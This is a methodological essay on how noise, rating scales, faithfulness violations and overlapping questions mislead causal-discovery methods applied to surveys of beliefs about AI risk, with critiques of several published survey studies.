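Zheng and colleagues warn against lowering the threshold for rank until a hidden variable appears. The graph also doesn't show what the hidden variables are, just as FCI's double-headed arrows don't. They note that a hidden variable resembling a known trait may combine several groups of questions or result from the method's assumptions. This matters especially for a survey with one question per belief. If its answers had equal tetrad products and no zero partial correlations, an analyst could reasonably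 infer that something unmeasured connects them. The data wouldn't justify calling it "pessimism", because it could equally be the respondents' actual D.

With three or more differently worded questions about each belief, the analyst could treat T, K, A and D as the hidden variables and look for a disposition behind them. A question about a risk unrelated to AI would also help, since general gloominess should raise that answer too, whereas a person who only adjusts T, K and A to fit a high D has no reason to change it.

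### What several populations add

Surveying more than one population can reveal the direction of influence between hidden causes. Suppose expecting rapid progress makes people worried, and that in every country 80% of those who expect it are worried, compared with 20% of the rest. In one country half the people expect rapid progress, and in another 80% do. The share who expect rapid progress is then 80% of worried people in the first country and 94% in the second, and 20% and 50% of people who are not worried. Only the percentages of each group who are worried stay the same across countries, which indicates that expectations affect worry, assuming that the countries differ only in how common the expectation is.

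Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, apply this reasoning to causes that surveys measure only indirectly. Their method makes two main assumptions:

- The same hidden views lead to the same distribution of answers in every population.
- All the populations share one causal graph, and each differs from the others in only a few of its causal relations.

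The method doesn't need to know in advance which relations differ. It estimates how probable different graphs are, instead of returning only one.

In World Values Survey data collected between 2017 and 2022, with countries as the populations, Garg and colleagues found hidden variables that they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. In their model, the first two appear to influence the third. In American political data, divided by region and by how urban an area is, they found largely a single dimension matching the split between the parties. They also had a language model generate a version of the American data with known changes built in, and the method recovered partisanship and opinions on four issues. This is a useful check, but generated answers may be tidier than real ones.

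The first assumption may not hold for surveys about AI. In the expert survey, respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates. That difference is useful to the method if it reflects different beliefs. But these respondents may instead use percentages differently, in which case the same belief leads to different answers in different populations, and the method could treat a difference in how people answer as a difference in belief.

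Surveying more populations may not separate a general disposition from a noisily measured D, because in both explanations one hidden variable affects all four answers. A population with a higher average on that variable will have higher answers to all four questions, in proportion to the loadings. An event that directly changes only one belief would be more informative. Suppose a campaign in one country persuades people that AI could cause a catastrophe without discussing timelines, takeoff or alignment. T, K and A should rise there too if D drives them, but only D should rise if they depend on a disposition that the campaign left unchanged.

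## How do noisy answers, rating scales and small samples mislead the tests?

Noise in the answers about D can make reasoning back from p(doom) look exactly like a shared disposition. Noise in A also undermines the basic test of whether K and D are independent given A.

Suppose that people reason K → A → D, and that both links have a strength of 0.6. K and D then correlate at 0.36, and their partial correlation given A is zero. Now suppose the survey measures K and D perfectly, but its question about A has a reliability of 0.7:

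1. Noise multiplies each of A's correlations by √0.7, or 0.84, so the reported A correlates at 0.50 with both K and D.
2. The correlation between K and D is still 0.36.
3. Their partial correlation given the reported A is (0.36 − 0.252)/(1 − 0.252), or 0.14.

People who give the same answer about alignment still differ somewhat in what they believe about it. Among them, those with a higher K tend to have a higher actual A, and therefore a higher D. K looks as if it affected D directly, and the more people answer the survey, the more convincing this false link becomes:

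| Respondents | Chance that a test at the 5% level finds the false K–D link |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 242 | 61% |
| 1,000 | over 99% |

With 100 respondents, PC will usually delete the edge between K and D and return the correct skeleton, K—A—D, but only because the test is too weak to detect the effect of the noise. With 1,000 respondents, it will almost always keep that edge, so every pair of beliefs is connected. Bootstrapping would not reveal the problem, just as it does not reveal a hidden disposition.

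The damage depends on which belief the survey measures badly. Noise in K or D alone weakens their correlations but leaves their partial correlation given A at zero. PC can also still find the collider in K → D ← A if the remaining correlations are strong enough to detect, because K and A stay uncorrelated however noisy D is. *Improving Bayesian Network Structure Learning in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2020) shows that the false edge appears when the noisy variable is in the middle of a chain or fork.

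*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues, 2018) proves the stronger result that holding a noisily measured third variable fixed can make two correlated variables independent only if effects happen to cancel. No survey measures A perfectly, so a non-significant partial correlation between K and D more probably reflects a small sample than a true zero.

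### When noise puts the wrong belief in the middle

Noise can also change the apparent order of a chain. Suppose that K → A has a strength of 0.5, A → D has a strength of 0.8, and the answers about A have a reliability of only 0.5. K then correlates at 0.35 with the reported A but at 0.40 with D, although D is further along the chain. The partial correlation is 0.17 between K and A given D, and 0.26 between K and D given A. With 100 respondents, a test misses the K–A partial correlation 62% of the time and detects the K–D one 74% of the time. PC's most likely output is therefore K—D—A, with p(doom) between the two premises.

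Blom and colleagues give an example in which exercise burns calories and burning calories leads to weight loss. If a researcher measures calories badly but weight precisely, the data can make it look as if losing weight causes the body to burn calories.

Simulations from genetics show how often such errors occur. In *The trouble with triples*, Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023) simulated three variables, one of which was always the middle of a chain or fork. Each measurement correlated with the true value at about 0.8 on average, which corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.66. The study used Bayesian model selection, which picks the most probable graph, instead of PC. With 200 observations, it chose the correct graph 41% of the time and a fully connected one 38% of the time. With 5,000 observations, it chose the fully connected graph up to 88% of the time.

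When Gastonguay and colleagues removed the fully connected graph from the options, the software was right 62% of the time with 200 observations and never more than 65% with up to 5,000. It always left out the link between the two variables with the weakest correlation. A badly measured belief correlates weakly with everything, so the software tends to place it at the end of the chain.

Switching to LiNGAM doesn't help with noisy answers. Noise in a respondent's answer about belief A doesn't affect their other beliefs, so the actual A is an unmeasured common cause of the reported A and everything else it affects. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) points out that this violates LiNGAM's assumption of independent noise.

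### Several questions per belief

The standard remedy is to ask several differently worded questions about each belief. If one question has a reliability of 0.7, the average of three equally reliable ones has a reliability of 0.875, as long as their errors are unrelated. In the first example, this reduces the false partial correlation from 0.14 to 0.07, but with 1,000 respondents a test would still find the false link about 55% of the time.

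A measurement model goes further by treating A as a hidden variable that affects all the questions about it. The model uses the correlations among those questions to estimate how noisy each one is, then estimates how the hidden beliefs are related. If A is measured by a single question with a known reliability of 0.7, dividing the observed correlation of 0.50 by √0.7 restores the true value of 0.6, and the partial correlation between K and D returns to zero.

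This correction makes the estimate less precise. In the example, even if the analyst knows the reliability exactly, the standard error rises by about 28%, so the survey needs about 65% more respondents to regain its precision. Asking three questions about each of four beliefs also requires 12 questions instead of four. In the 2023 expert survey, probably only about 82 people answered even one question on each belief.

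The correction can also be wrong if the analyst misjudges the reliability. When the true reliability is 0.7, assuming 0.8 leaves a false partial correlation of 0.07, and assuming 0.6 produces one of −0.10. Analysts can overestimate reliability if they compare answers to questions with nearly the same wording, because respondents who misread one will probably misread the other in the same way. They can underestimate it if they ask the same question again months later, because some people will have changed their minds.

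When the reliability is unknown, Blom and colleagues show how to put a limit on the noise. Their method requires four variables that satisfy all three tetrad equalities:

1. Subtract a small amount from the variance of one variable, such as A, as if that amount were noise.
2. Increase the amount until the partial correlations among the other three variables, given A, all reach zero.
3. The noise in A cannot be larger than this amount.

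In the earlier example of a shared disposition with a loading of 0.7 on A, the method would show that noise accounts for at most 51% of the variance in the answers about A. The analyst can then repeat each conditional independence test assuming different amounts of noise up to that limit. If the conclusion changes, the test result is "unknown", and reporting it that way is more honest than forcing a decision to keep or delete an edge.

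### Rating scales, rounding and skew

Even respondents who know exactly what they believe have to choose from the options offered. AI Impacts' 2023 expert survey offered five options for the difficulty of alignment, and 36% of respondents chose "harder". If their underlying views were normally distributed, the five-point answers would capture about 89% of the variance in those views, so the reliability of A could be at most 0.89 even without other noise. In the chain with links of 0.6, the scale alone would produce a partial correlation of 0.06 between K and D. Combined with other noise that on its own would reduce reliability to 0.7, it would produce 0.17.

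Analysts sometimes discard more information by splitting answers into "high" and "low". A split at the median keeps only about 64% of the variance in a normally distributed belief. Averin and colleagues explain that a test on grouped answers checks whether the groups are independent, not whether the underlying beliefs are.

One of the takeoff questions also has a coarse scale. Respondents rated the argument for explosive progress using five probability ranges, and 23% chose the lowest, 0 to 20%. Someone who thinks explosive progress is nearly impossible therefore gets the same K as someone who gives it a one-in-six chance.

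Questions that ask for an exact percentage avoid fixed categories, but people often round their answers. Rounding matters most when typical answers are small, as they are for D. In the skewed population from the discussion of LiNGAM, the median D is 5% and each standard deviation of worry multiplies the answer by about 2.7. If everyone rounded to the nearest 5%, about two-thirds would answer 0% or 5%. If everyone rounded to the nearest 10%, about half would answer 0%, which would combine people who see almost no risk with people who see a 4% risk.

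An answer of 50% can mean that someone has weighed the arguments and thinks catastrophe is as likely as not, or that they have no idea. Someone who has no idea then appears to be among the most worried respondents, though they may just be unsure.

The three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 2023 survey had median answers of 5% to 10% but means of 14% to 19%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers than the rest. Such high answers strongly influence an ordinary correlation.

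### Choosing a correlation

The usual Pearson correlation treats the difference between 5% and 10% as equal to the difference between 50% and 55%, and the steps on a rating scale as equal. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the answers, so extreme percentages have less influence. A polychoric correlation estimates the correlation between the beliefs behind the answers. It assumes these beliefs are normally distributed and that each respondent picks the category their belief falls into. It uses the share of people in each category to locate the boundaries between categories, then finds the correlation that best reproduces how often each pair of answers occurs.

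Suppose that the underlying A and D correlate at 0.50, that people report A on the five-point scale with the shares found in the expert survey, and that they report D as a skewed percentage. In a large sample, the three methods would give:

| Method | Correlation between A and D |
|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.34 |
| Spearman | 0.46 |
| Polychoric, with D grouped into ranges | 0.50 |

Averin and colleagues caution that a partial rank correlation of zero is not the same as conditional independence. The discrepancy is tiny with well-behaved data. For example, in a chain of normally distributed beliefs with links of 0.6, the partial rank correlation between K and D given A is 0.01 instead of zero. Rank correlations are a sensible default for beliefs about AI.

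Polychoric correlations are better in principle but need more data, and some answers are rare. Only 3% of respondents, about two out of 82, rated alignment "much easier" than other problems. When Fisher's z test is applied to polychoric correlations, its standard error is also too small, because it ignores the uncertainty in inferring beliefs from rating categories. Polychoric correlations don't correct for other noise, such as respondents wavering between two categories, because they assume that everyone picks the category that matches their belief.

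A chi-squared test compares the number of people who gave each combination of answers with the number expected under conditional independence, so it assumes nothing about the distance between categories. With five categories each for K, A and D, there are 125 combinations. Even 242 respondents would average fewer than two per combination, far too few for a reliable test.

### Tests designed for coarse answers

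Two recent tests correct for the coarse scale. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of them and proves that the scale creates a false dependence. If K and D are independent given A, and the three beliefs are normally distributed and all correlated, then K and D are always dependent given a version of A reduced to categories. Using more categories makes this dependence smaller but never removes it.

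Their test splits each variable into high and low answers and estimates the underlying correlation from how many respondents are high on both. In the expert survey, 57% of respondents rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI. If half of all respondents count as having a high D and the two beliefs are unrelated, 28.5% should be high on both. If the actual share is 37%, the underlying correlation is about 0.5. The test does this for every pair of variables and calculates the partial relationships from the results. Its standard error accounts for the detail lost by splitting the answers.

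In simulations with 100 to 2,000 observations, this test wrongly rejected conditional independence about 5% of the time, the intended rate. Fisher's z and chi-squared tests made this error much more often, and their error rates rose with the sample size. But the new test needed about 1,000 observations for satisfactory power, probably because reducing every answer to high or low discards much information.

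In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) use every combination of categories instead. Their test kept false rejections near 5% and improved power, especially in small samples. They also ran PC on simulated data with 100 to 2,000 observations of ten variables, each reduced to three categories. PC recovered the graph better with the 2025 test than with the 2024 one. With Fisher's z or chi-squared tests, its results got worse as the sample grew. Those tests found more of the true edges, but mainly because they kept so many edges, true or false.

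Both tests are worth using on a survey with at least several hundred complete answers, but they assume that the underlying beliefs are jointly normal. They also assume that people choose their categories without error, so in the example they would correct the ceiling of 0.89 but not the other noise in A.

### Questions that overlap

An edge between two answers can come from the wording of the questions. For example, D includes part of A when it is measured with the extinction question that mentions human inability to control AI. If this overlap alone created a correlation of 0.3 between A and D, a test with 242 respondents would detect it over 99% of the time, and PC would draw an edge that reflects how the researchers defined D.

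When two questions almost restate each other, PC may instead delete edges that should stay. If the two answers always match, holding one fixed leaves no variation in the other, which then appears independent of every other belief. This violates faithfulness, because the independence comes from the duplication and not from the causal graph.

Near-duplicate questions are almost as bad. Suppose the answers to two questions about alignment correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.5 with K. The partial correlation between K and either question, given the other, is only 0.09. With 82 respondents, PC would delete the edges between K and both questions about three times in four, leaving K unconnected to alignment despite the correlation of 0.5. Including the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome and the probability of extinction as separate variables risks the same result. Combining such questions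 into one score before running PC, or using them together in a measurement model, is better.

Answering habits also create correlations that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose K and D are both percentages, and a general tendency to give high percentages accounts for 10% of the variance in each. In the chain with links of 0.6, this tendency would produce a partial correlation of 0.15 between K and D even if the survey measured A perfectly. Using different answer formats for different beliefs reduces this effect.

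### Effects that nearly cancel

Even if answers were measured perfectly, effects that nearly cancel would still be a problem. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) gives an example that we can adapt to beliefs. Suppose that K raises D with a strength of 0.72. Enthusiasm for technology, which the survey doesn't measure, raises K with a strength of 0.9 and lowers D with a strength of 0.8. The correlation between K and D is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, even though K has a large effect on D.

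Faithfulness rules out this exact case but allows cases arbitrarily close to it. If K's effect on D were 0.70, the correlation would be −0.02, and the population would satisfy faithfulness. Detecting such a correlation with 80% power takes about 19,600 respondents. A smaller survey would probably suggest that K has no effect on D.

For any particular faithful population, a large enough sample makes an error unlikely, which Robins and colleagues call pointwise consistency. But the size needed depends on how close the population's causal paths come to cancelling out, which the analyst doesn't know. They prove that if there may be hidden common causes, or if the order of the variables is unknown, no single sample size works for all faithful populations, whatever test or estimator the analyst uses.

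Associations can nearly cancel even when every effect is positive and there is no hidden cause. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) studies a three-variable graph that we can read as K → A, K → D and A → D. Suppose the effects are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, with equal noise in each belief. D is a collider between K and A, so holding D fixed creates a negative association that exactly offsets the positive effect of K on A. PC therefore deletes the edge between K and A and returns K—D—A. Everyone in this population reasons from the premises to p(doom), but an analyst could read the graph as evidence that they reason from p(doom) to the premises.

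An analyst can rule out near-cancellation by assuming strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence implied by the graph to have a partial correlation above some minimum size. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that any minimum above zero makes it possible to guarantee results at a known sample size. But the assumption can exclude many populations. Uhler and colleagues show that if every effect is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, at least 27% of the possible combinations of effects in a chain of four beliefs produce a dependence no larger than 0.1. A survey of a few hundred people would often miss a dependence that small.

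The problem is much worse in larger graphs. Uhler and colleagues simulated graphs with ten variables, each linked to about two others. In about 90% of them, at least one real dependence had a partial correlation below 0.01, and detecting even a correlation of 0.01 would take about 78,000 respondents. Stronger effects helped when the graph was a simple chain or tree, but made little difference when many paths connected the same variables, as they would if beliefs about AI all influence one another.

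These figures depend on how Uhler and colleagues sampled the effects, and real beliefs may have fewer dependences that are too small to detect. Missing one such dependence also doesn't make every edge in a graph wrong. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) gives a guarantee under a different assumption, which limits how close effects can come to cancelling among three variables that are all directly connected to each other. An analyst still has to justify that limit from outside the data.

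### How errors add up over many tests

One wrong test can change several edges and arrows, so the PC algorithm is less likely to find the whole graph than to get any one test right.

The table gives the approximate chance that PC, using tests at the 5% level, returns exactly K—A → D ← T, the graph of the first population used to illustrate PC. The calculation treats most of the possible errors as independent.

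| Respondents | A measured perfectly | A measured with a reliability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 300 | 85% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 15% |

With perfect measurement, PC's chance of finding the correct graph stops rising at about 85%, because the graph contains three true independences and the tests wrongly reject each one 5% of the time. Lowering the significance level as the sample grows would fix this. With a noisy A, more respondents help at first, because PC stops missing real dependences. Then the tests become powerful enough to detect the false link between K and D, and PC is almost always wrong.

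Standard corrections for multiple testing do not suit PC well. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which could be 24 for four beliefs. With 82 respondents, a test would then miss a correlation of 0.25 about 80% of the time. Averin and colleagues report that most software applies no correction, though some variants of PC control the expected share of false edges among those they keep. These variants limit errors due to chance, but they can't remove an edge when noise or overlapping questions create a real dependence between the recorded answers.

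## What have graphs estimated from AI surveys found?

No published study seems to have run PC, FCI or a partial correlation network on T, K, A and D, even though anyone can download the individual answers to the 2023 expert survey. Researchers have estimated graphs from other surveys about AI, but the questions in those surveys overlap only partly with these four beliefs. The graphs give some idea of how opinions about AI are related, though parts of them result from the analysts' choices rather than the answers.

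### Two worldviews among AI experts

Field's survey comes closest, because its respondents were AI experts and several of its questions were about control and catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, 87 reached the final section of the survey. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale of agreement. With the scale reversed, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" is close to A, and a statement that catastrophic risks are overstated is close to D. No statement was about takeoff.

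Field drew a network of the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus a question about when people want AGI. An edge joins two answers if they correlate at 0.25 or more with a p-value below 0.05. With more than about 60 respondents, the p-value condition makes no difference, because any correlation of 0.25 or more is significant. Chance is unlikely to explain the edges, because even if all nine statements were unrelated, a survey of 111 respondents would produce such an edge only about one time in seven.

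Field describes two clusters:

- **"AI as controllable tool":** future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated.
- **"AI as uncontrollable agent":** drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

The edges are correlations that don't control for any other variable, so they can't show whether beliefs are linked by a shared disposition or because people infer one from another. A shared disposition behind three beliefs would produce a triangle, but so would a chain in which neighboring beliefs correlate at 0.6, because the two ends would correlate at 0.36.

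The two clusters may be opposite ends of a single scale from relaxed to worried. As stated, Field's rule draws edges only for positive correlations. Suppose a single outlook has a loading of 0.6 on every "tool" statement and −0.6 on every "agent" statement. Statements from the same cluster then correlate at 0.36 and get an edge, while statements from different clusters correlate at −0.36 and do not.

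Heninger mentions a different pattern, in which opinions on whether AGI is simple correlate with each other but not with opinions on whether alignment is hard. Someone could then worry about one topic but not the other. Field's clusters contain opposite answers on the same topics, which fits a single scale better than two independent ones.

A few respondents may also account for much of the pattern. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their nine published averages are all multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. They rated "risks are overstated" at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics, and "we can always turn off our AIs" at 1.29, compared with 2.93. The gap between them and everyone else adds about 0.14 to the correlation between the two statements, more than half of the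 correlation needed for an edge.

### Wanting AGI and expecting it

The timing question in Field's network asks when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". It does not measure T, because a person can expect AGI next year and wish it would never come. In Field's data, people who want AGI soon tend to be less worried, whereas the usual hypothesis about T and D is that people who *expect* it soon are more worried, so treating the question as a measure of T would reverse the sign of the correlation. People with a high D would also naturally want to delay AGI, so an arrow from D to desired timing is at least as plausible as the reverse.

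One of the nine statements, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", does involve expected timing, but combines it with a judgement about priority. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could agree or disagree, depending on how much preparation they think AGI needs.

### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field also suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. In the conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but this correlation is −0.23, too weak for an edge under Field's own rule. If all 111 people answered both questions, the correlation's 95% confidence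 interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

Other comparisons are mixed. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off our AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Probably about 23 people were familiar with instrumental convergence, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

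At least three graphs fit a link between familiarity and concern:

- **Familiarity → concern.** People who learn the arguments find them convincing.
- **Concern → familiarity.** People who think the risk is overstated see no reason to read about it.
- **Familiarity ← community → concern.** People who join the AI safety community learn its vocabulary and adopt its views.

The safety researchers alone could produce most of the correlation. If they rated their familiarity two points higher than other respondents did, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, this would create a correlation of about −0.16 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within each group. Holding profession fixed would test this, but only weakly, because there are so few safety researchers.

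Field's reading experiment is more directly relevant to the first graph because it gave randomly chosen respondents some of the arguments. One group read an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, another read Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a third read part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes rapid progress in the near future. A fourth group read a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to establish an effect, and the four groups reacted similarly.

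Field suggests that this resistance reflects robust worldviews, but the sample may also have been too small to detect a change. The 87 participants were split into groups of about 22 per reading. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8, a comparison of two groups would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.6 points or more on the five-point scale, and one short text is unlikely to have that much effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the idea that familiarity raises concern.

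An earlier survey of language technology researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), also reported correlations between pairs of opinions. It added a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that vary most between people. Neither method tests whether two opinions are still related when other opinions are held fixed.

### A causal-looking graph of German opinion

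Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, estimated a graph with arrows from telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which a polling firm conducted for the German government from 26 to 28 June 2023. The graph has 22 variables on demographics, voting intention, exposure to information about AI, opinions about AI and attitudes to regulation. Two of them are loosely related to A and D: fear that AI will become uncontrollable, and whether people see AI developments as a risk, an opportunity or both. The survey did not ask about timelines or takeoff.

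Cremaschi and colleagues estimated a Bayesian network, a DAG with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables with arrows into it. They used tabu search with AIC on 2,000 bootstrap samples and combined the results into one graph. They published this graph but not how often each arrow appeared.

Interest in AI is the hub. It has arrows to whether people search for information, discuss AI with friends, see AI in the media, feel informed and have heard of the EU's AI regulation. It also has arrows to whether they see AI as a risk or an opportunity and whether they think it will make life easier. Fear of uncontrollable AI lies further along:

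interest → AI will make life easier → AI will become uncontrollable → view of EU regulation → support for legal requirements

Fear also has an arrow to the belief that AI will spread misinformation.

The differences between groups are sometimes large. In the fitted network, 40% of very interested people have heard of the EU regulation, compared with 7% of people with no interest. Among those who strongly agree that AI will make life easier, 68% see it as an opportunity, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagree. Among people who think the EU regulation is not strict enough, 60% strongly fear that AI will become uncontrollable, compared with 29% of those who think it is appropriate. About 90% of respondents support legal requirements for AI.

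### Which arrows the ordering imposed

Cremaschi and colleagues forbade some arrows before the search began. Opinions and exposure could not affect demographics or voting intention, and opinions could not affect exposure. They counted interest in AI as exposure, so any arrow between interest and an opinion had to point to the opinion. The data support a link between being interested in AI and seeing it as an opportunity. But someone might become interested *because* they see an opportunity, and these restrictions ruled out that direction.

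Voting intention also had to come before opinions about AI. This assumption is probably right for most people in 2023, when few would have chosen a party because of AI, but the arrow from voting intention to support for regulation is not evidence for it.

The search chose the directions within each group of variables. It drew an arrow from education to age, which is wrong as a causal claim because education does not change a person's age. The two are probably linked because teenagers have not finished their education and older generations had fewer years of it. Tabu search gives every edge an arrow, so the arrows between opinions need some other support.

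Some of the arrow directions have indirect support. Age has an arrow to the belief that AI will make life easier, and opinions cannot change anyone's age. The graph has no edge between age and fear of uncontrollable AI, so Meek's first rule gives an arrow from that belief to fear. Applying the rule again gives the arrows from fear to misinformation and to the view of EU regulation. A reasonable assumption about age therefore determines several directions, if the edges missing from the graph are really absent.

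Those missing edges are weak evidence, because some edges in this kind of network add many probabilities to the model, and AIC penalizes each one. Fear has four possible answers, so the model has three probabilities for each combination of its causes' values. That makes 12 with one four-level cause, and 48 if age, which has four groups, is added. AIC keeps the extra edge only if the improvement in fit would be significant at about the 0.04% level, compared with 16% for an edge between two yes/no answers. Even with all 1,506 respondents, the search would miss a partial correlation of about 0.15 between age and fear roughly half the time. If it did miss such a correlation, the argument for the other arrows would fail.

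A hidden common cause would also undermine the argument. General anxiety about technology could lead people to doubt that AI will make life easier, fear losing control of it, and expect misinformation. The search could not represent such a cause.

### What "driven by" means

Cremaschi and colleagues write that fear of uncontrollable AI is "driven by" concerns about misinformation and by the perception that regulation is too weak. In their graph, both arrows run the other way, from fear to each of these views. They also write that this fear drives the view of regulation. Two opinions can influence each other, but a DAG cannot represent this because it cannot contain loops.

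The wording comes from the Sobol index, which the article defines as the share of the variance in one answer that another answer accounts for. The index measures how well one answer predicts another, whatever the direction of the arrows. An answer can predict another well without driving it, as wet grass predicts rain.

The reported percentages also look much larger than the definition allows. For example, the article reports that interest accounts for 70% of the variance in whether people have heard of the EU regulation. Overall, 22.6% of people have heard of it, and the share ranges from 6.8% to 40.2% across levels of interest. Given these figures, interest can account for at most 16% of the variance, however many people are at each level.

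For other predictors, the published probabilities are enough to calculate the share exactly:

| Answer | Predictor | Share reported | Share calculated from the published probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the EU regulation | Voting intention | 26.6% | 2.1% |
| Has heard of the EU regulation | Has searched for information about AI | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Supports legal requirements | View of the EU regulation | 32.9% | 4.5% |
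| Supports legal requirements | Voting intention | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| Supports legal requirements | Has seen AI in the media | 12.3% | 1.7% |

The calculated share is about 8% of the reported share for the first answer and 14% for the second. The reported figures therefore seem to be shares of the small part of the variance that the network explains, rather than of the total variance. On this reading, interest is still the best predictor of awareness of the regulation, but it accounts for about 6% of the variance, and most of the variation is unrelated to any of the measured variables.

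Cremaschi and colleagues say in their limitations that answers collected once limit causal conclusions and that their ordering cannot establish what came first. This is accurate, but hard to reconcile with the phrase "driven by".

They also estimated separate graphs for people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity, including those who answered "both" in each graph. Only the risk graph has an arrow from voting intention to support for regulation. They conclude that risk-oriented people form opinions more ideologically, and opportunity-oriented people more technocratically. But each graph uses only about 60% of the sample, so an edge can be missing because there was too little data to detect it. And since seeing AI as a risk is an opinion with several causes, dividing people by it can change the correlations among those causes.

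### Different graphs for different people

PC assumes that the same causal graph describes everyone. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (Rafe and Das, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method sorts people into groups by their answers and estimates a separate DAG for each group. The paper applies the method to eight questions about excitement, personal benefit, control, trust and regulation from the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of Americans.

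The method found five groups among 4,788 respondents. The two largest each contained about 37% of the sample, and their graphs had eight and six edges. The smallest contained 140 people, and its graph had three edges. Questions about regulation were closely connected in three of the groups but not in the second-largest.

Rafe and Das tested how well the graphs predicted the answers of people left out of the estimation. The average squared error was 0.675 with one graph for everyone, 0.525 with five groups and no graphs, and 0.501 with five groups and five graphs. Most of the improvement came from sorting people into groups, and about a seventh came from giving each group its own graph. As the equations are written, the method uses all eight of a person's answers to determine which groups they resemble, including the answer being predicted, which gives the grouped models an advantage over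 the single graph.

Grouping people by their answers can itself change the graphs. Suppose two normally distributed answers correlate at 0.5, and we split people by whether the sum of their two answers is above or below average. Within each group the correlation is only 0.04, although a single relationship holds for everyone. Rafe and Das's method is more flexible than a fixed split because it estimates the groups and the graphs together, but a difference between two groups' graphs does not prove that their members reason differently.

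The groups were also moderately stable at best. In 20 bootstrap samples, the method assigned people consistently about 73% of the time and found four groups on average instead of five. Some differences in the arrows may also be arbitrary, because the method scores graphs with BIC, which cannot distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class.

### General outlooks and AI

A shared disposition behind T, K, A and D might be an outlook that has little to do with AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, looked for such outlooks in provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They trained a model to predict the answer from 287 other questions, but did not estimate a graph.

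The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was whether people think science and technology make the world better. It was often among the ten best predictors in 20 of the 24 countries. Removing this question barely weakened the model's predictions, evidently because other answers contain much of the same information. Given one person with a favourable view of AI and one with an unfavourable view, the model identified which was which 77% of the time with the question and 75% without it.

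Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinion of AI. The share with a favourable view ranged from 49% among religious traditionalists to 62% among secular people who value private choice. Group membership accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in opinions of AI. Broad worldviews, at least as this method defines them, are therefore weak predictors of whether a person likes AI.

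The influence of a single outlook may also vary. In nine of the groups, optimism about science was clearly associated with a favourable view of AI, but the strength of the association varied more than threefold. In four religious and traditional countries the association was negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A one-factor model with the same loadings for everyone would miss such differences. Flanders and Nungsari describe their analysis as exploratory and do not claim that the associations are causal. They had only one question about AI, so they could not study how beliefs about AI relate to each other.

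Sun and colleagues estimated a partial correlation network from a survey of Chinese nurses that included 15 questions about AI. The hope of acquiring AI skills had the strongest connections overall, but they were not significantly stronger than those of worry about patient safety or unease about future AI use. Its high ranking may also reflect overlapping questions, since another item asked whether nurses hoped for training in AI. The other answers predicted about 89% of the variance in each of these two items. Sun and colleagues list redundant questions as a limitation and say that their design cannot identify causes or targets for intervention.

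Their survey also measured general fear of technology, which correlated at 0.35 with negative attitudes to AI but only −0.11 with positive ones. Positive and negative attitudes correlated at only −0.15 with each other, so hopes and worries about AI seem to be largely separate among these nurses. The true correlation could be more strongly negative if some nurses tended to agree with any statement.

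### Comparing the studies

| Study | Respondents | Closest questions to the four beliefs | Method | Source of the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 AI experts | Control of AI, whether risks are overstated | Ordinary correlations | No arrows |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | 1,506 people in Germany | Fear of uncontrollable AI, AI as risk or opportunity | Tabu search with AIC | Imposed ordering and search |
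| Rafe and Das | 4,788 Americans | Personal benefit or harm from AI | Groups with separate DAGs | Search |
| Flanders and Nungsari | 40,960 people in 24 countries | Whether AI is good or bad for humanity | Prediction and grouping | No graph |
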